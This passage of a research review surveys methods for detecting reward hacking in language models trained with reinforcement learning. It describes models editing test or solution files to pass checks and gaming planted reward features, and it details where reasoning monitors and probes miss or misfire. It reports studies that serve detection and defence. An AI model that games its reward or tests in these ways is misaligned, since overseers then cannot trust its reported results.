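The test was weak, though, because the exploiter's gap was estimated from the same unreliable weights, and with 20 subsets per policy, a correlation of 0.44 could easily be off by 0.2. Better diagnostics might exist, but these six have not been shown to detect anything more specific than a large change.

### Which actions the policy takes

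The last column of the table separates the exploiters from the benign policies better. The share is at most 0.05 for the benign policies, including the one that had moved far from the logging policy, and 0.15 to 0.16 for the exploiters. A guess counts if the logging policy gives it a probability of about 0.15/156, or 0.001. In the coding example, the reference gives the test file a probability of 0.001 and the new fence label 0.1. This measure would count the test file but not the fence label, which reverses the ranking by KL divergence.

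But rare actions are not specific to exploitation either. The worse player's share was 0.12, although its proxy score had fallen, and the policy with an unchanged goal score had the same share. That policy was an exploiter by the usual definition but not by the study's stricter rule. It had at first met the stricter rule too, when its goal score fell by 0.051, but two repeats of the same training gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, so the first result was another case of preselection bias.

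The author names two kinds of policy that could break the pattern, an exploiter that uses only actions plausible under the logging policy and a benign policy with unusual preferences, but built neither. The exploiter seems likely in practice, since RLVR mostly promotes tokens that the base model already ranked among its top three.

The study used one small model, one flawed proxy and one random seed for each evaluation. Its exploiters didn't arise from reinforcement learning, and seven attempts to produce one that way failed. In the early attempts, exploiting the proxy offered only about 0.03 to 0.04 in extra reward. In the sixth, it offered about 1.2, and games lengthened to six guesses midway through training, but the policy returned to normal play by the end. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help.

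The author finally wrote a program that chased yellow tiles and trained the model to imitate it. The exploiters' strange guesses may therefore be copied from the program. Imitation alone doesn't explain them, because the much better player also learned from a program and had a share of only 0.01. But a policy that discovered the exploit on its own might have chosen more ordinary words.

### Which file contains the exploit

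The *Countdown-Code* experiments are a cleaner test of location because every exploit changes an identifiable file. The 7B model cheated by editing the test file and the 3B model by editing the solution file, so an auditor who flagged every edit to the test file would have caught nearly all of the 7B model's cheating and none of the 3B model's.

Flagging edits to the solution file wouldn't fix this, because honest answers also edit that file to fill in the missing expression. The auditor would have to read the edit to check whether the target and the given numbers were still the same, whereas location alone was enough to identify the other exploit. About 7% of the 3B model's cheating changed the given numbers as well as the target.

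Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. The 7B model's SFT examples came from o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept only examples that passed the tests, as is common, but this filter doesn't remove successful cheating. They suggest these examples taught the model a particular method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

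A separate experiment varied only the share of cheating examples in the SFT data, keeping the total at 2,000. Qwen2.5-3B later settled at a cheating rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples contained cheating, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% did. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases, but got there sooner when more of the examples contained cheating. A company that finds cheating in its SFT data therefore has good reason to test for that exploit, and it can choose where to test before looking at any divergence.

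### How early the reward comes within reach

Position can also mean how much reasoning a model needs before it can get its reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026) cuts off the reasoning at increasing lengths, forces an answer at each cut and estimates the expected reward. An exploit is usually easier than the task, so an exploiting model reaches a high reward early. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. A model whose reward jumps from 0 to 0.9 after the first tenth of its reasoning and stays there scores 0.81, while one whose reward rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 scores 0.45.

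This works even when the written reasoning looks innocent, and it outperformed the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model, by more than 65%. But a change of format could imitate the signal, because a capable model that answers first and explains afterward also reaches its reward early, without any loophole. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an early run in which a small model was already printing its answer before its working. Training then removed the working, which had no effect on the reward.

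### When exploitation begins

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL, in which the flaw in the reward is known because they put it there. One LLM judge scores a response on its merits, and a second checks for a planted feature. The training reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

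where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set output format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its clean score stalled or fell.

They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the two scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. They then asked a detection agent, a language model with analysis tools, to find the same step from the responses and the combined score alone:

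| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio in early training | Exploitation begins (step) | Best agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

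An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in others during the first 60 steps. Such features were generally exploited sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good work. Early exploitation would then be hard to distinguish from improvement, because both would appear in the same responses.

The agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, and then narrowed down when the shortcut spread. Two simpler monitors that read each step's reasoning in isolation missed three of the six runs. The agent's largest error was for the set format, which spread slowly. Even when asked for that format directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. These comparisons cover only runs with exploitation, so they don't measure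 false alarms.

The known answer here is a training step, but the same environment could test a scan over tokens. An auditor could mark the words that trigger the bonus and check whether the scan finds them. The policy trained on the clean score alone would supply part of the benign fine-tune baseline. The two runs in which the policy never took the bonus would serve as controls, and the set format would test a case that is both a format change and an exploit. No published study appears to have done this. The clean judge is also a language model with biases, so the marked words might not be the only ones that earn undeserved reward.

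The environment also shows that a better score doesn't rule out exploitation. On a medical benchmark, the starting model scored 42.8 and the cleanly trained policy scored 47.4. The three exploiting policies scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1, so two of them still outscored the starting model.

### Separating style from the rest of an exploit

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, looked for the boundary between style and exploitation inside eight reward models. Each model turns a response into a vector $h$ and scores it as $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a fixed vector called the reward head. They assembled 1,203 pairs of responses, each with a good answer and one that used an exploit, such as citing an invented authority or dropping a necessary caveat.

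For each type of exploit they targeted, they took the pairs in which the reward model wrongly preferred the exploit and averaged the differences between the two vectors. Scaled to length 1, this average is the exploit's direction, $v$. They also computed a style direction, $s$, by comparing long good answers with short ones, and split each exploit direction into two parts:

$$v = (v \cdot s)\,s + v_{\text{rest}}.$$

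They then removed each part from the reward head and measured how often the reward models gave the good answer the higher score. Before any removal, the average rate on the targeted types was 62.0%.

| Removed from the reward head | Average change (percentage points) | Range over eight reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Style direction | −0.8 | −15.4 to +8.6 |
| Remainder | +5.3 | +1.8 to +8.3 |
| Whole exploit direction | +16.7 | +8.7 to +27.9 |

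Removing style alone didn't help on average, and it made one model much worse. Part of the reason is that the pairs were designed in a way that left little difference in style. The exploiting answers kept the length and structure of the good ones, and averaged only 1% more words in the professional subjects where the targeted types occur. Style might matter more for exploits that change the layout.

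Removing the whole direction had over three times the combined effect of removing its two parts separately. Liu and colleagues conclude that style and content interact, but the way they counted successes could also explain much of this. For one type of exploit, the average misjudged pair differs exactly along $v$. Because the score is linear, the effects of the two removals on the gap between the pair's scores add up. The success rate, however, changes only when the gap reverses. If the exploit leads by 3 points, removing the style part might reduce the gap by 1 and removing the remainder by 2.5, so the preference would change only when both are removed.

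Under either explanation, discarding the style part of a difference can leave much of the exploit in place. The researchers studied what reward models overvalue and did not train policies on the edited models, so the experiment can't show where a policy would diverge after learning these exploits.

### A detector that scores every token

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* reports the most precise localization so far, with a detector that uses one model's activations instead of comparing two models' probabilities. The detector was trained before the cheating had developed. Another language model wrote about 1,000 coding responses, of which some used an exploit, some considered one and rejected it, and some solved the task honestly. The detector was trained on GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it processed these responses. GPT-OSS-20B cheated in only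 about 0.25% of its own responses.

The researchers then applied the unchanged detector to a version of the model that had undergone 360 steps of reinforcement learning in an environment with three loopholes. They tested it on 553 responses, 278 of which counted as cheating under fixed rules. A randomly chosen exploit token scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 99.5% of the time, based on 76,296 exploit tokens and 827,627 others. This figure excludes passages that only considered an exploit, which are among the hardest to classify.

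The researchers flagged a whole response as cheating if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. This rule caught all 278 cheating responses and falsely flagged 14 of the other 275, for 100% recall and 95% precision. The precision depends on how common cheating is. If only 1% of responses involved cheating, the same error rates would give about 10 correct flags and 50 false ones per 1,000 responses, a precision of roughly 17%.

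The 14 false alarms were a mixed group:

| What the response contained | Responses |
|---|---|
| An exploit considered and then rejected or abandoned | 6 |
| A fixed answer returned for every input, after reasoning that called this a "hack" | 3 |
| Suspicious code that the rules did not count | 2 |
| A proposal in the reasoning to end the test process early | 2 |
| A decision to cheat, but no final answer | 1 |

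Some of these look like real attempts to cheat that the rules missed. In others, the detector seems to have reacted to the subject of cheating rather than a decision to cheat. One of the two responses with suspicious code called a Python exit function, which might stop the tests early. But the detector mainly flagged the sentences where that response denied using such a trick.

The researchers also used the token scores to intervene, adjusting the model's activations only at tokens that scored above 0.5. On 64 problems, detected exploits fell from 24 to none, and honest solutions that passed the tests rose from 12 to 14, although more responses ended without an answer. Adjusting every token could also stop the exploits, but it could leave the model unable to write any code. A simple linear probe used in the same selective way also reduced detected exploits to zero, so the benefit came largely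 from choosing which tokens to adjust.

Results from a version of the detector trained without labels support measuring early. On average, the activations began to resemble those typical of cheating before the first token the judge had marked as part of an exploit.

### When a text search is enough

The forum post on probes reaches a less favorable conclusion about activations. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted the answer you get by reading every minus sign as a plus. The model found this loophole only after the author put the wrong value in the prompt, added an example of copying it, and made the problems harder. Cheating then rose from 0% to 100% in about five training steps.

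*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that a linear probe on a model's activations ranked cheating responses above honest ones with an AUC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt classified every response correctly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance. A further experiment required at least four lines of working in an attempt to produce a disguised exploit, but the model solved the problems honestly and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. These were single runs of one small model, so they don't rule out that larger models would learn to disguise an exploit.

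The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 553 coding responses were labeled by rules that searched the final answer for known exploits, so a text search using the same rules would have matched the labels perfectly. The detector improves on such a search only when the search has nothing to match, as when the model is still writing, or in the response where it decided to cheat and then ran out of space.

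The company in the coding example can likewise check directly whether a response changed the test file, which is easier and more reliable than inferring it from activations or divergence. A scan would be most useful for exploits that nobody has written a rule for, but these experiments mostly tested exploits the researchers already knew.

### Gains from a reward that contains no information

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards decided by coin flips. A policy can't learn to exploit such a reward because nothing the policy writes can raise it. Some models still became much better at arithmetic, even though the reward carried no information about which answers were correct.

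In one experiment, the researchers replaced the text of every training question with random tokens but kept the template and the instruction, which asked the model to solve a math problem, show its reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. Training on these prompts raised the accuracy of a partly trained version of OLMo-2 7B on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole training prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The improvement therefore depended on the instruction and template.

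The instruction specifies where the answer goes, but it also tells the model to do mathematics and to reason step by step. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so this gain may not come from format alone. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to produce its correct answers more reliably. Regrading the same responses with a program that accepts an answer anywhere in the text, as Lyu did for RLVR models, would show how much of the gain comes from the answer line.

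An auditor therefore can't take higher accuracy and a cluster of divergence near the template as proof that the policy learned anything from its reward. Adding models trained on coin-flip rewards to the benign baseline could be useful, because any divergence they show must have a cause other than exploitation. They couldn't replace the rest of the baseline, because they would not reliably learn the harmless formatting that a real reward encourages.

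Such a baseline would also need many runs from the same starting model. In a test of 12 OLMo-2 checkpoints from the later stage of pretraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 26.8. Even when two checkpoints learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, one gained an average of 13.7 points and the other only 2.9.
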